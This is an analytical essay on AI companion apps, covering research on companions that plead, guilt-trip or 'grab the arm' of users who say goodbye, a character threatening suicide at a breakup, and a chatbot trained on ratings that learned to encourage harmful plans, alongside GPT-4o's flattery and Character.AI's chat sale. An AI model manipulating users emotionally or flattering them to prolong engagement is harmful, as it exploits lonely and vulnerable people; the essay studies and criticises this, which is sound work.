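Massimo Renzo's account deals with this better. He thinks a manipulator turns a person's ability to act on reasons against her. The woman would have a good reason to stay up for a friend in distress. But if the companion feels nothing, its plea only seems to give her the same reason, and the company profits from her kindness.

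### Manipulation that nobody planned

There may be no schemer behind a companion's farewells, although both accounts bring one to mind. If a company's software tests a hundred goodbyes and keeps the ones after which people write the most, it might settle on pleading without any employee having thought of it. Training on users' ratings could have a similar result, as in the simulations where a chatbot learned to encourage harmful plans in the few users who rewarded it for doing so.

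A plea can bypass someone's reason or play on a weakness no matter who or what chose it. Some philosophers think manipulation also requires intention. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) quotes Susser and colleagues' fuller definition, which begins with the word "intentionally". For Marcia Baron, it is enough to aim to get someone to do something and be reckless about the means. A company that sets software to lengthen sessions and never checks how the software does this would probably meet that standard.

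In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk (2024) argues that influence can be manipulative without intention. It is manipulative if it has a goal and the choice of method has nothing to do with showing the person a reason. By this definition, YouTube's "watch next" recommendations can be manipulative, because the system picks videos that keep people watching, whether or not they have any reason to watch them.

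This view may cover too much. Klenk discusses a politician who gives voters sound arguments only because she expects sound arguments to win the election. On this view, she counts as a manipulator even though the voters get good reasons. *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* cites this kind of breadth as the reason few philosophers have tried to define manipulation without intention.

Whether anybody planned the plea makes little difference to the woman at half past ten. It matters more for deciding how much to blame the company, but only until its managers learn that the companion begs people to stay, because leaving it that way is then their choice.

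### How companion apps reply to a goodbye

Some companions do beg users to stay. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested six popular apps. Instead of using real people, they had GPT-4o play a user, exchange four pairs of messages with a companion and then say goodbye. They repeated this 200 times on each app, and two of the researchers sorted the 1,200 replies to the goodbyes.

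The researchers judged 59% of the replies manipulative on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. They found none on Flourish, a wellness app made by a public benefit corporation. The paper's headline figure of 37% is the average for the other five apps (374 of 1,000 replies). With Flourish included, it would be 31%.

The category of manipulative replies is broad. About a third of them protested that the user was leaving too soon, as a polite host might. About 8% of all replies on the five apps implied that the user's departure would hurt the companion. In 5% of all replies, the companion held the user back, usually by describing it as if in a story. On three of the apps the researchers talked to randomly chosen popular characters, and some users may pick a possessive character because they enjoy the drama.

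De Freitas and colleagues found that users said goodbye in about 12% of conversations on Flourish and 23% on Cleverbot, an older chatbot. But the share was above half in some of the longest conversations, so the heaviest users probably see these replies most often.

Flourish shows that a companion app can let users leave, but it differs from the other apps in both purpose and business model, so the comparison can't explain why they use tactics to keep users. Advertising doesn't explain the pattern neatly either. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai all carried ads, yet PolyBuzz and Talkie used the tactics at the highest rates of the other five apps, and Chai at the lowest. The researchers leave open whether developers wrote these tactics into the apps or training produced them.

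### Why people stay

De Freitas and colleagues tested the effect of such replies in experiments with more than 3,300 US adults. In one, 1,161 people chatted for 15 minutes with a companion built on GPT-4, then said goodbye. The companion responded with either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies, and people could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In another experiment, 1,137 people imagined getting one of these replies from an app they used and rated how likely they would be to quit.

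| Reply to the goodbye | Share of the apps' manipulative replies | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Intention to quit (0–100) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral farewell | – | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Hinting at something more to say | 16% | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabbing the user's arm | 13% | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Demanding an answer | 20% | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Protesting that it is too soon | 34% | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
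| Pleading that it needs the user | 21% | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

The apps also used a sixth tactic, carrying on as if nobody had said goodbye, in 3% of the manipulative replies. The experiments left it out. (The shares add up to more than 100%, presumably because some replies combined two tactics.)

Every manipulative reply kept people in the conversation longer than the neutral one. The most effective, "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing," raised the average number of messages from 0.23 to 3.60, which the paper reports as up to 14 times more. The multiple is so large because people write almost nothing after the neutral reply. The absolute difference was about three messages and 80 seconds.

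People didn't seem to stay because they were enjoying themselves. In another experiment with 1,160 people, the hint raised curiosity by 15 to 18 points on a 100-point scale but didn't change how much people expected to enjoy continuing. Anger also explained some of the extra messages in the first experiment, but not the extra time, which suggests that people wrote back briefly to object. Guilt explained neither. Participants reported these feelings after the chat, so they may not have remembered them exactly.

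The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had kept writing after a manipulative reply. About 75% of these people repeated that they were leaving, and 43% were polite about it. After the companion grabbed one person by the arm, that person offered to come back later, "Maybe after 8:00 pm EST".

This is good evidence that a reply can increase engagement without giving people anything they enjoy. It is weaker evidence that people stayed against their will, because the researchers had told them when to say goodbye, and some may have been happy to carry on.

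Manipulation can also lose a company customers. All five replies struck people as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, and three of them made people more inclined to quit. The replies in which the companion pleaded or grabbed the user's arm also made people more inclined to warn others about the app. But the hint, which kept people longest, had no measurable effect on their intention to quit. So a company that kept the replies that prolonged conversations and dropped those that drove users away would end up using the hint.

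### A companion that needs looking after

Pleading kept people for the shortest time of the five. The participants had known the companion for only fifteen minutes, and De Freitas proposes that a companion's distress affects people more strongly when they are already attached to it.

De Freitas starts from two systems that psychologists distinguish in close relationships. The attachment system leads people to seek comfort when they are upset, and the caregiving system leads them to comfort others who are upset. An AI companion that comforts a user and also seems to suffer engages both systems. If she leaves, she gives up a source of comfort and abandons something that appears to need her. He calls this "caregiving-system capture".

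A companion app could affect a user even if she knows she is talking to software. Muldoon and Parke (2025), in *Cruel companionship*, borrow the philosopher Tamar Gendler's term "alief" for an automatic reaction that can conflict with what a person believes. Someone may be sure an AI companion has no feelings and still feel cruel for closing the app.

*Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) reports several cases that look like this. It draws on interviews with 16 people who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions as young adults, most of whom also shared parts of their chats. One woman's companion repeatedly asked whether she really loved him, and she kept swearing that she did. When a man mentioned that he was tired of studying, his companion said it wondered whether he would stop talking to it once his life got better, and he asked what was worrying it.

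Another woman's companion threatened to kill itself when she tried to break up with it. A user of the app had created the character, basing it on someone in a book who had a mental illness, so the company may never have intended such a threat. She was still frightened enough to avoid AI relationships afterwards.

The study had only 16 participants, some of whom the researchers found through their public posts, so it can't show how common such cases are. It also can't separate the wish to give care from ordinary affection. De Freitas offers two predictions that could help separate them. The first is that simulated distress should keep people engaged longer the more attached they are. The second is that people who feel responsible for a companion should replace more of their human contact with it, even after accounting for the comfort it gives them, because nobody else receives the care they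 give it. He thinks older people who have lost family or pets may be especially vulnerable, as may adolescents.

### The engagement–wellbeing paradox

Muldoon and Parke think the underlying problem is how companion companies make money. What they call the "engagement–wellbeing paradox" is that these companies can profit from prolonging the loneliness they claim to relieve. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

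1. Companies earn more when people keep using their companions.
2. Loneliness keeps people using them.
3. So companies gain when their users' loneliness lasts.

Muldoon and Parke call the result for users "cruel companionship", after the cultural theorist Lauren Berlant's "cruel optimism", an attachment to something that promises happiness but stands in its way. Muldoon and Parke describe three ways this can happen. Constant affirmation makes the companion hard to give up, the company that runs it can change its personality or price at will, and the user gets out of practice with people. They also hold that software can't meet the need for connection at all. That claim is disputed, but the argument about incentives doesn't depend on it.

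Companies earn more from continued use, though often not much more. Muldoon and Parke cite an estimate by the investment firm Ark Invest that companion apps make about three cents per hour of use from subscriptions and could make five times as much with advertising. At those rates, someone who chats for an hour a day brings in about $11 a year, or $55 with advertising.

Limits on free messages tie a company's income to use more closely than a flat subscription does. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants had an AI boyfriend who angrily blocked her when they argued. Winning him back used up her free messages for the day, and then she had to pay for more.

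Folk and Dunn's surveys give some evidence that loneliness leads to more use. But loneliness may bring people to an app without keeping them there. De Freitas and colleagues note that companion apps have long sessions but lose many users in the long run. Someone who is still lonely after three months may decide that the app doesn't work.

The conclusion therefore depends on who cancels. In this made-up example, an app costs $10 a month.

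| What happens to the users | Share cancelling each month | Average stay | Income per subscriber |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| They stay lonely but find the app comforting | 10% | 10 months | $100 |
| They become less lonely and move on | 15% | 6.7 months | $67 |
| They stay lonely and lose faith in the app | 20% | 5 months | $50 |

The paradox holds if the choice is between the first two rows, because the company earns $33 less from each person it helps. It fails if people notice that they are no better off, as in the third row. Reputation could also close the gap. If one in three of the people who move on persuades a friend to subscribe, one in three of those friends does the same, and so on, the helpful app also earns $100 for each original subscriber.

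An app can also retain users while helping them. De Freitas cites a six-week study in which students who used a wellness companion became less lonely than students without one and felt more connected to their university. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants thought his companion was worth $40 because it helped his mental health. In Li's texting experiment, the group whose loneliness fell most was also the most likely to continue. Muldoon and Parke accept that a company's interests can partly align with its users' and that not everyone is harmed.

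So the first row of the table is a realistic danger, even though the paradox isn't inevitable. In the French experiment, people enjoyed their conversations with AI while becoming lonelier, and users who enjoy an app have little reason to blame it. Bad publicity may stop a companion from begging, because anyone can post a screenshot of that. It is less likely to stop a slow rise in loneliness that users don't connect with the app.

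A company can profit from loneliness without causing it. The greater risk is that it keeps whichever version of its product loses the fewest subscribers and never finds out whether they are less lonely. Cancellations also protect some users better than others. A housebound woman has less reason to cancel than a student with friends down the corridor, so the company loses fewer subscribers when it fails isolated people, who need companionship most.

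## Who decides what a user needs?

A company that stops treating long sessions and renewals as proof of a good product needs another way to judge what its users need. The housebound woman chose to chat until half past ten. If the company cuts her evenings short because it thinks she should ring her sister, it replaces her view of a good life with its own.

Paternalism means interfering with someone's choices, against her will, for her own good. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that an adult's own good is never enough reason to force her to do something, partly because she knows her own circumstances better than anyone else. A chatbot company is in a particularly poor position to overrule a user. It knows her only from what she types, and it may say a restriction protects her wellbeing when the real reason is cost or fear of a lawsuit.

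The objection that companies shouldn't override users' choices applies to only some design changes. A company doesn't override a user's choice when it stops its companion from saying "one more thing" after she says goodnight, because she has already chosen to leave. The company also has to make some decisions for her, such as how warm the companion sounds by default and whether it asks about her sister. The objection is strongest against time limits that adults didn't ask for and the removal of features they value.

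### Three standards

Under the simplest standard, present choice, a product serves someone well if it gives her what she picks now. This keeps the company from imposing its opinions on her. But the standard relies on revealed preferences, so it has all their problems.

A second standard is what the user would endorse on reflection. In *Facts and Values* (1986), the philosopher Peter Railton proposed that a person's good is what she would want for herself if she were fully and vividly informed about herself and her situation. Sam Altman expressed a similar view in August 2025. He wrote that he would be proud if people relied heavily on ChatGPT while making progress towards their own goals, but that it would be bad if ChatGPT nudged them away from their long-term wellbeing, "however they define it".

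This standard leaves the final say with the user, but nobody can consult a fully informed version of her. A company can only ask her as she is, at a calm moment, perhaps after a week without the app. Her answer may also depend on how long she has used it, since a long relationship with a chatbot can change how she judges it. Someone who has never tried a companion chatbot may be just as biased against it.

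The third standard is an objective list of things that are good for people whether or not they want them. Derek Parfit used the term in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) for theories of this kind. Most lists include friendship and knowledge. Adam Grant, an organisational psychologist quoted in The Star, relies on a similar claim when he writes that friendship is mutual by definition and that chatbots "aren't companions–they're servants". This standard can explain why a happy life inside Nozick's experience machine might still lack something. Its weakness is that somebody has to write the list, and a company would probably write one that suited its product.

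### The man with an AI partner

Suppose a man of fifty has had an AI partner for two years. He works from home, sees friends perhaps three times a year, and says he is happier than he was in his marriage. Khazanah Research Institute cites a study of almost 3,000 people in which 21% of those who chatted with an AI as a romantic partner said they preferred it to communicating with a real person. Some of them probably resembled this man, though the figure doesn't show that they saw few people.

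By present choice, there is nothing to fix. The company should keep the service running and leave him alone.

By the standard of reflective endorsement, the answer depends on how he judges the two years when he looks back on them. He might decide that he had been hiding, or he might remember his marriage and feel sure he had chosen well. The company can't tell from his contentment which he would conclude, but it can avoid making the question harder for him to ask by telling him plainly that the partner may change or disappear, and by letting him see how the time he spends with it has grown.

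By most objective lists of what is good for people, he is missing something important, however happy he is. Monash University's *AI imaginary friends no substitute for human connection* adds that digital companions can't provide physical company and could reduce people's opportunities for touch and mutual aid. If he falls in the shower, his digital partner can't help him up. But most of these lists also include running one's own life. Many people lived alone and liked it before chatbots existed, and nobody expected their landlords to intervene, so the fact that he is missing something doesn't settle what the company may do about it.

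Unlike a landlord, a company that provides an AI partner can earn more when a user turns down an invitation. Suppose a man mentions that a colleague has asked him out for a beer, and his AI partner responds sulkily. If he stays in, that counts as his preference under the standard of present choice. But on reflection he would probably resent the sulking, and he has lost a chance of friendship. The company can therefore have a duty not to discourage him from going without having a duty to make him go.

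### Replika and GPT-4o

Companies and users usually don't have to settle what a product is worth to the people who use it until a company takes it away.

In February 2023 Replika's maker, Luka, removed erotic roleplay, a feature it had advertised and charged for. Luka presented the change as a safety measure. Earlier that month, Italy's data protection authority had ordered the company to stop handling Italians' data, citing risks to children and emotionally fragile people. Many users said their AI partners had turned cold overnight, and moderators of a Replika forum on Reddit posted links to suicide-prevention services.

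*Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI* (2024), by De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, found that after the update many users felt their companion had become somebody else, although its name and appearance were the same. The more strongly people felt this, the more they mourned, and the less they valued the new version.

In March Luka let people who had joined before 1 February switch back. Its chief executive, Eugenia Kuyda, wrote that the only way to make up for the loss was to give users their partners back "exactly the way they were". New users didn't get the feature. This compromise was better than it may look, because a company that decides it should never have offered a feature can still owe it to the people it encouraged to depend on it.

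OpenAI made a similar mistake in August 2025, when it released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on the same day. After protests it restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within days, and Altman admitted that it had been wrong to withdraw models people relied on so suddenly. In January 2026 OpenAI gave about two weeks' notice that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that newer models offered much of what people had liked about GPT-4o, and that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Users petitioned again, and some pointed out that they would lose their partners the day before Valentine's Day.

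The 0.1% figure is weak evidence of how much the model mattered. Most users couldn't choose GPT-4o because OpenAI offered it only to subscribers. Even so, 0.1% of ChatGPT's users is several hundred thousand people. A usage share also gives the same weight to someone who would barely notice the change as to someone who had talked to the model every night for a year. Still, a company can't keep every old model running forever for the users most attached to it.

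The protests against GPT-4o's retirement don't prove that the model was good for the protesters. OpenAI had withdrawn an update to it in April 2025 because of its flattery, and people can grieve for a relationship that was bad for them. But OpenAI defended the retirement by pointing to low use and better replacements. If it believed that GPT-4o harmed the people most attached to it, it owed them that explanation, which they could then have disputed.

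### Children and teenagers

Mill excluded children from his argument, and each standard has to change for them. A fourteen-year-old's present choices carry less weight, partly because she is less likely to notice that an affectionate character serves a business. The reflective standard is also harder to apply, since she isn't yet the adult who would do the reflecting, and the companion may influence who that adult becomes. Judgements about her needs therefore have to rely more on something like an objective list, including friends her own age and practice at falling out with them and making up. Parents make such judgements all the time, and a letter from American state attorneys general asked AI companies to see children "through the eyes of a parent" (National Association of Attorneys General, 2025).

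Singapore Law Watch cites a 2025 survey by the charity Common Sense Media in which 72% of American teenagers had used AI companions and 52% used them at least a few times a month.

Several families sued Character.AI, claiming that their teenage children had killed or harmed themselves after using its chatbots. In January 2026, the company and Google, which had licensed its technology, agreed to settle several of the cases, so no jury ruled on the chatbots' role in those cases.

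On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November. It first limited their chats to two hours a day, then lowered the limit over the following weeks, and planned to let them make videos and stories with the characters instead (Fortune, 2025). In a statement quoted by The American Bazaar, the company said people had raised questions about "how teens do, and should, interact with this new technology". Futurism points out that the announcement mentioned neither the lawsuits against the company nor any internal safety research. Without such research, outsiders couldn't tell whether the company had found evidence of harm or was mainly limiting its legal risk.

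A ban can hurt the teenagers it is meant to protect. KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids* reports that a bioethics professor at the University of California, Berkeley, asked the state to warn parents that some teenagers might harm themselves when the chats ended. It also describes a boy who became despondent when his mother took away his phone as a punishment. After he died, she came to see his despondency as a mixture of withdrawal and grief. Character.AI said it had consulted teen safety experts and given users lists of other forums and mental health resources.

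That case supports ending the chats gradually and informing parents, but it doesn't show that Character.AI should have kept them open, since a product that a child can't safely lose is a poor product to sell to children. A teenager who hid the app from her parents would have gone through those four weeks alone, and *Bloomberg Government's Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues (2025)* reports doubts about how the company would tell who was under 18.

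### Selling the chats

Adults could still use Character.AI as before, but the company was running out of money. It filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports that the company partly blamed enormous legal costs but said the business would have been unsustainable even without them. The company told users in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that it would close the platform if nobody offered to keep it going.

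The platform's assets included everything people had told their characters. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026) summarises the objection of 42 attorneys general to the sale. They said the sale covered the chat histories of more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Some people had confided in characters posing as therapists or doctors. The records also included risk scores the company had given to users it flagged. According to the attorneys general, the company had told users in its privacy policy that it didn't sell personal information.

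The sale gave users little say. *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), which Character.AI posted on its blog on 5 November, gave people until 18 November to file a written objection with a Delaware court. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, found that the standard contract for bidders left out all nine protections that an earlier group of attorneys general had asked for. In a later article, *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (2026), Rijo reports that the first agreed deal depended on a court order letting the chats move without asking users again, and that the privacy promises would end once the sale closed. The buyer was Smirks and Pangs. Constantin (2026), in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*, reports that the company had existed for one day when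 Character.AI picked it.

Smirks and Pangs won the auction in December with a bid of over $32 million. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company denies that this is a sale to a data buyer. It says the chats are moving so that people can keep their characters and histories, and that no account belonging to someone under 18 will move. The court has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December.

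A woman who loves her AI companion needs the new owner to have her chats, because the companion won't remember her without them. But those chats also contain everything she confided to a company that had promised not to sell them. Excluding minors' accounts from the sale resolves the most serious complaint but does nothing for adults.

Asking each adult would settle most of this. People who still use the app could choose at their next login whether to move, download or delete their chats. People who left two years ago have little to gain from continuity, so the company could delete their chats unless they objected. A buyer might pay less for a platform with fewer users and less data, leaving less for the company's creditors, but they have a weak claim to money that depends on breaking a promise to users.

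### What a company owes attached users

Most companies may discontinue a product when they like, but Character.AI marketed its product as "AI that feels alive", according to Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety. A company that invites people to treat software as a partner should expect some of them to do so, and it takes on duties that makers of ordinary products don't have.

Giving notice is the easiest of these duties, and neglecting it is the hardest to excuse. GPT-4o's users got no notice the first time the model was withdrawn and about two weeks the second time, while Character.AI's teenagers got four weeks. A retiring therapist would normally tell her clients months ahead and suggest somebody else. An emergency can justify less notice, but the high cost of running an old model isn't an emergency.

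Users care most about continuity, which companies are least able to promise. A bankrupt company can't keep its promises, and a company may need to change a companion that encourages someone to starve herself, even if she likes it as it is. Replika kept the old version for existing users, which works when the company merely no longer wants to sell that version. Companies could also set aside subscription revenue to fund a few months of service if they fail.

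Letting people export their chats is easy, and Character.AI did so during its bankruptcy. But an export preserves less than it seems to. Replika's users kept their chat histories in 2023, and many still felt they had lost someone because the companion's manner had changed. Plenty of people would want to keep their chats, as they might keep letters from an old relationship, but they couldn't continue the conversation with a downloaded file.

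The most contested duty is helping users leave. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) lists four traits that may do harm, including the lack of natural endpoints and users' vulnerability to a company discontinuing the product. A companion can continue unchanged for as long as the user subscribes, while human relationships change when someone moves away or has a baby. The paper presents its account of the causes and effects as hypotheses to test. One suggested remedy, which UT Austin describes as "pre-programmed mortality", is for designers to build an ending into the companion from the start.

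A planned ending could be a kindness to a grieving widower who signs up for six months of company, and it isn't paternalistic because he agreed to it in advance. It would be clearly paternalistic for a designer to end a contented fifty-year-old man's relationship with his AI companion because the designer thinks two years is long enough. If he wants to leave, the product should help him, for example with a setting that reduces his hours each week and a companion that doesn't beg him to stay.

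### One rule for unequal users

These duties are harder to set because companions can affect people differently. *How AI companions could deepen social inequality*, by Zhang Qiyang, Zhang Renwen and Liu Nan (*Nature Human Behaviour*, September 2026), makes a "rich-get-richer" argument, which SmarterArticles' *The Loneliness Divide* (2026) explains. People with strong families and friendships tend to use a companion to supplement them, for instance by rehearsing a difficult conversation. Lonely people are more likely to use one as a substitute, and over time they may lose practice at dealing with people. So the same app could help the first group and leave the second worse off.

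The paper organises existing evidence rather than reporting a new trial. It builds on earlier research about internet use. In 1998 Robert Kraut and colleagues reported that new internet users had become slightly lonelier and more depressed. When they returned to the same households, most of the harm had faded. But in a second, larger sample, described in 2002, internet use predicted better outcomes for extraverts and people with more support, and worse outcomes for introverts and people with less support. The evidence on AI companions includes the survey of Character.AI users, which leaves cause and effect unclear.

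There is also evidence against the argument. The loneliest students in the trial of the therapy chatbot Kai improved most. SmarterArticles describes a 2024 study of 1,006 students who used Replika, 90% of whom were lonely. Thirty said without prompting that Replika had stopped them thinking about suicide. The study had no comparison group, but a ban might have been very dangerous for those thirty students. Isolated people also have less company to lose now. They may lose the chance of meeting someone next year, but no experiment has lasted long enough to measure that.

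If the argument is right, an AI companion's average effect is a poor guide to whether it is safe for isolated people. Whether isolated people should have different rules from everyone else is less clear. A daily limit strict enough to protect an isolated man would annoy a sociable woman who uses the app to practise for job interviews. It would also leave the man with an empty evening, while the woman would easily find something else to do.

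Setting limits only for isolated users would be worse in some ways. The company would have to identify them, and many would find it humiliating to learn that they had too few friends to use the full version. The list would also be useful to anyone who wanted to exploit these users. Uğuz (2026), in *Are AI Companions Creating A Novel Form of Discrimination?*, warns that companions may turn emotional vulnerability into a profitable category of behaviour. The attorneys general found Character.AI's risk scores among the data for sale, although the scores may have begun as a safety measure.

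For adults, the better rules are probably ones that apply to every user but matter most to isolated ones. Banning companions from pleading with users to stay, or requiring companies to give three months' notice before changing a companion, would hardly affect a sociable user but could make a great difference to someone who talks to nobody else. The company wouldn't need to know which users are isolated. These rules wouldn't give isolated people friends, however. Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash, fears that cheap companions will give governments an excuse not to provide the care that lonely people lack, and no rule about how a companion behaves can prevent that.

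## Choosing better things to measure

A company that has promised not to plead with its users still has to decide which version of its product to keep. It uses metrics to make that decision, so critics of engagement metrics have proposed alternatives.

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) draws on the workshop of platform experts that Milli and colleagues cited, and describes where a platform can use these signals. The platform can predict a signal and include the prediction in the formula that orders posts. It can also use a signal to decide whether to launch a new feature after testing it for a week or two. Or it can withhold its recent changes from some users and compare those users with everyone else after six to twelve months. A measure that takes a month to collect is too slow for the formula or the launch test,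 unless the company finds something quicker that predicts it.

### Surveys about single posts

To use a survey in ranking, a platform asks a random sample of viewers a question such as "Was this video worth your time?" It trains a model on their answers to predict how everyone else would answer, then adds the prediction to the weighted sum. Random sampling helps because a small share of users often supplies most of the likes and comments. But the predictions are rough. One platform at the workshop reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions explained only about 4% of the variation.

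Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a system of this kind for short videos. Meta surveys viewers on how well a video matches their interests. Judging by their answers, 48.3% of the matches identified by Meta's older rules were correct, compared with 63.2% for the new model. In tests on more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ones fell by 6.8% and engagement rose by 5.2%.

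Ratings rose in part simply because the system had learned to predict the answers, as it was trained to do. Interest is also a lower standard than value. Someone who fears she is ill may find that every video about the disease matches her interests and still be terrified by them.

Companies have a commercial reason to use such surveys if doing so brings people back. The experts at the workshop thought it can, but Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence. Some has appeared since. Meta says its survey model improved retention, and *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) reports gains in retention and watch time from a week-long test. *SaFRO* (2026) describes a longer test at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company that tuned its search results for satisfaction. Retention became higher than in a version tuned for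 engagement, and the gap kept growing for 60 days. Companies ran all these tests on their own products, and 60 days isn't very long, but the results suggest that a platform can aim for user satisfaction without reducing retention.

Commercial goals can also come to determine what a company measures. *Retentive Relevance* (2026), by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta, compared survey questions by how well the answers predicted whether someone would return to watch videos the next day. A model given data on the person's habits and the video was right 78% of the time. Adding the person's answer about whether the video had been worth their time left the figure at 78%, while adding their answer about how likely they were to return for more posts like it raised the figure to 83%.

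They then used predicted answers to the question about returning to help rank videos. A video got a fixed bonus if the predicted chance of a positive answer was above 0.76, and a penalty that grew as the chance fell further below 0.38. Over 14 days, visits per user rose by 0.03%, and people marked videos "not interested" 2.6% less often.

Users apparently saw fewer videos they disliked, which is worth having. But whether a video had been worth someone's time told Meta almost nothing extra about whether she would return the next day. A company that keeps only the questions that predict returns will therefore drop the one about value, and its survey will become a roundabout measure of engagement. (Value and return may be more closely linked over months, which next-day data can't show.)

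A company can also skew a survey's results through its choice of wording. Cunningham and colleagues cite a claim by former Facebook employees that the company picked the question "Is this post good for the world?" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation. That may have been sensible, but it means the question partly served to justify a decision Facebook had already made.

### Ranking by stated values

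*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* describes a system that lets a person say what she wants from her feed as a whole, rather than only rate individual posts. A language model scores each post on the 19 values from Epstein's study, and she sets a weight for each value. Suppose she gives caring a weight of 1 and dominance a weight of −1. A post about finding a neighbour's dog that scores 4 for caring and 0 for dominance gets 4 points. A taunt about an election that scores 1 for caring and 5 for dominance gets −4 and drops to the bottom of her feed.

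In two experiments, with 141 and 250 people, the researchers showed participants their own X feeds in both orders, without labels. People could tell which feed reflected their values, though this was harder when they had adjusted several values at once. Users can therefore recognise the effect of the controls, but that doesn't mean the controls make them better off.

Epstein, who helped build the system, told Stanford that such feeds might do little more than echo personal tastes. The feeds that Milli and colleagues re-ranked showed this risk, because they became less partisan mostly by dropping the other side's posts. Writers could also learn to make their posts sound caring if a language model rewarded it.

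Most people would never use the controls, either. According to Cunningham and colleagues, few users change their ranking settings on most platforms. An internal Meta document found that 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to turn the option on, but 35% left them hidden when hiding them was the default. If value controls worked the same way, whoever set the default weights would choose the values for nearly everybody.

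### Bridging, and turning down extreme accounts

Bridging means favouring posts that people on opposing sides approve of. Suppose 90% of left-wing readers and 10% of right-wing readers like post A, while 45% of each group like post B. If the groups are the same size, post A has the higher average approval, 50% against 45%. A simple bridging rule would rank each post by the lower of its two approval rates, which would put B first, with 45% against 10%.

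In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of this idea. They used a browser extension to change what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 American election. Participants got either the normal feeds or one of five alternatives, most of which used some form of bridging. One replaced political posts with others that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value. Another moved up posts that showed qualities such as compassion and curiosity, and moved down insults and outrage.

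On average, the alternatives reduced hostility between supporters of the two parties by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other one shrank by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. People spent slightly less time each day on Facebook and Reddit but about 20 seconds more on X, so healthier ranking doesn't always reduce the time people spend on a platform. But they reported slightly worse experiences, by 0.038 standard deviations, mostly because of the alternatives that added news or posts challenging political stereotypes.

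The effects might be larger if a whole platform changed, because the extension didn't alter feeds on phones and writers had no reason to adapt. Even so, the feed based on posts that both parties would value didn't clearly reduce hostility by itself. Similarly, in an experiment described in the University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users*, bridging raised agreement between liberals and conservatives only in some cases.

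Bridging also addresses a different problem from loneliness. Stray and colleagues found no effect on wellbeing, and a feed can be fair to both parties without connecting its reader with anyone.

William Brady of Northwestern University and his colleagues tested "diversified extremity", which means reducing the prominence of extreme accounts. The university's *Researchers found that ‘diversifying’ social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* describes their trial, which appeared in *Nature* in May 2026. They gave 2,000 American users of the social network Bluesky one of three feeds for eight weeks around the same election. One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, one showed the newest first, and one used diversified extremity.

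The engagement feed showed people roughly 37% more moral outrage and political content than the newest-first feed before the election, and nearly 80% more afterwards. The diversified feed showed less toxic content than the engagement feed throughout. After the election, users of the diversified feed also said they enjoyed Bluesky more than users of the engagement feed did.

The two descriptions of the method disagree about whether the algorithm demoted toxic posts directly. Northwestern University says it demoted people who post extremely often and also made toxic posts less likely to appear. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) says it only demoted the accounts that engagement ranking amplifies, and that it wasn't instructed to moderate content. If it did demote toxic posts directly, the fall in toxicity is less impressive, because some of it followed automatically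 from the design. The finding about enjoyment doesn't have this problem, but Bluesky's users lean left and may be unusually keen on a calm feed. A determined poster could also try to get around the rule by spreading posts over several accounts.

### What OpenAI says it optimises

A new measure can change a chatbot only if developers use it in training or in choosing between versions. In *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI plays down time spent and clicks as signs of success. The company said it cares more about "whether you leave the product having done what you came for", and that spending less time in ChatGPT often means the product worked. It also tracks return visits. OpenAI said it had changed how it used feedback since the flattery episode in April and was improving how it measured long-term usefulness.

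Checking whether a user got what she came for is a good test when she wants a letter to her landlord. This test is harder to apply when someone comes for company every evening, because nothing marks the point at which she has had enough.

OpenAI's publications since then don't show how it weighs these aims. In October 2025 it estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment, and it added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models. But in the adoption figures it released in 2026, it still counted messages and kinds of task.

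### Slower questions for chatbots

Asking users the same question again later is the simplest way to catch a misleading first impression. In *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (2026), people who set goals with a chatbot were at first more willing to recommend it than a control group was to recommend its own task, by 0.86 standard deviations. Two weeks later, the difference had fallen to 0.32. The chatbot had also made people feel more accountable for their goals, but after two weeks it did no better on this measure than a written questionnaire.

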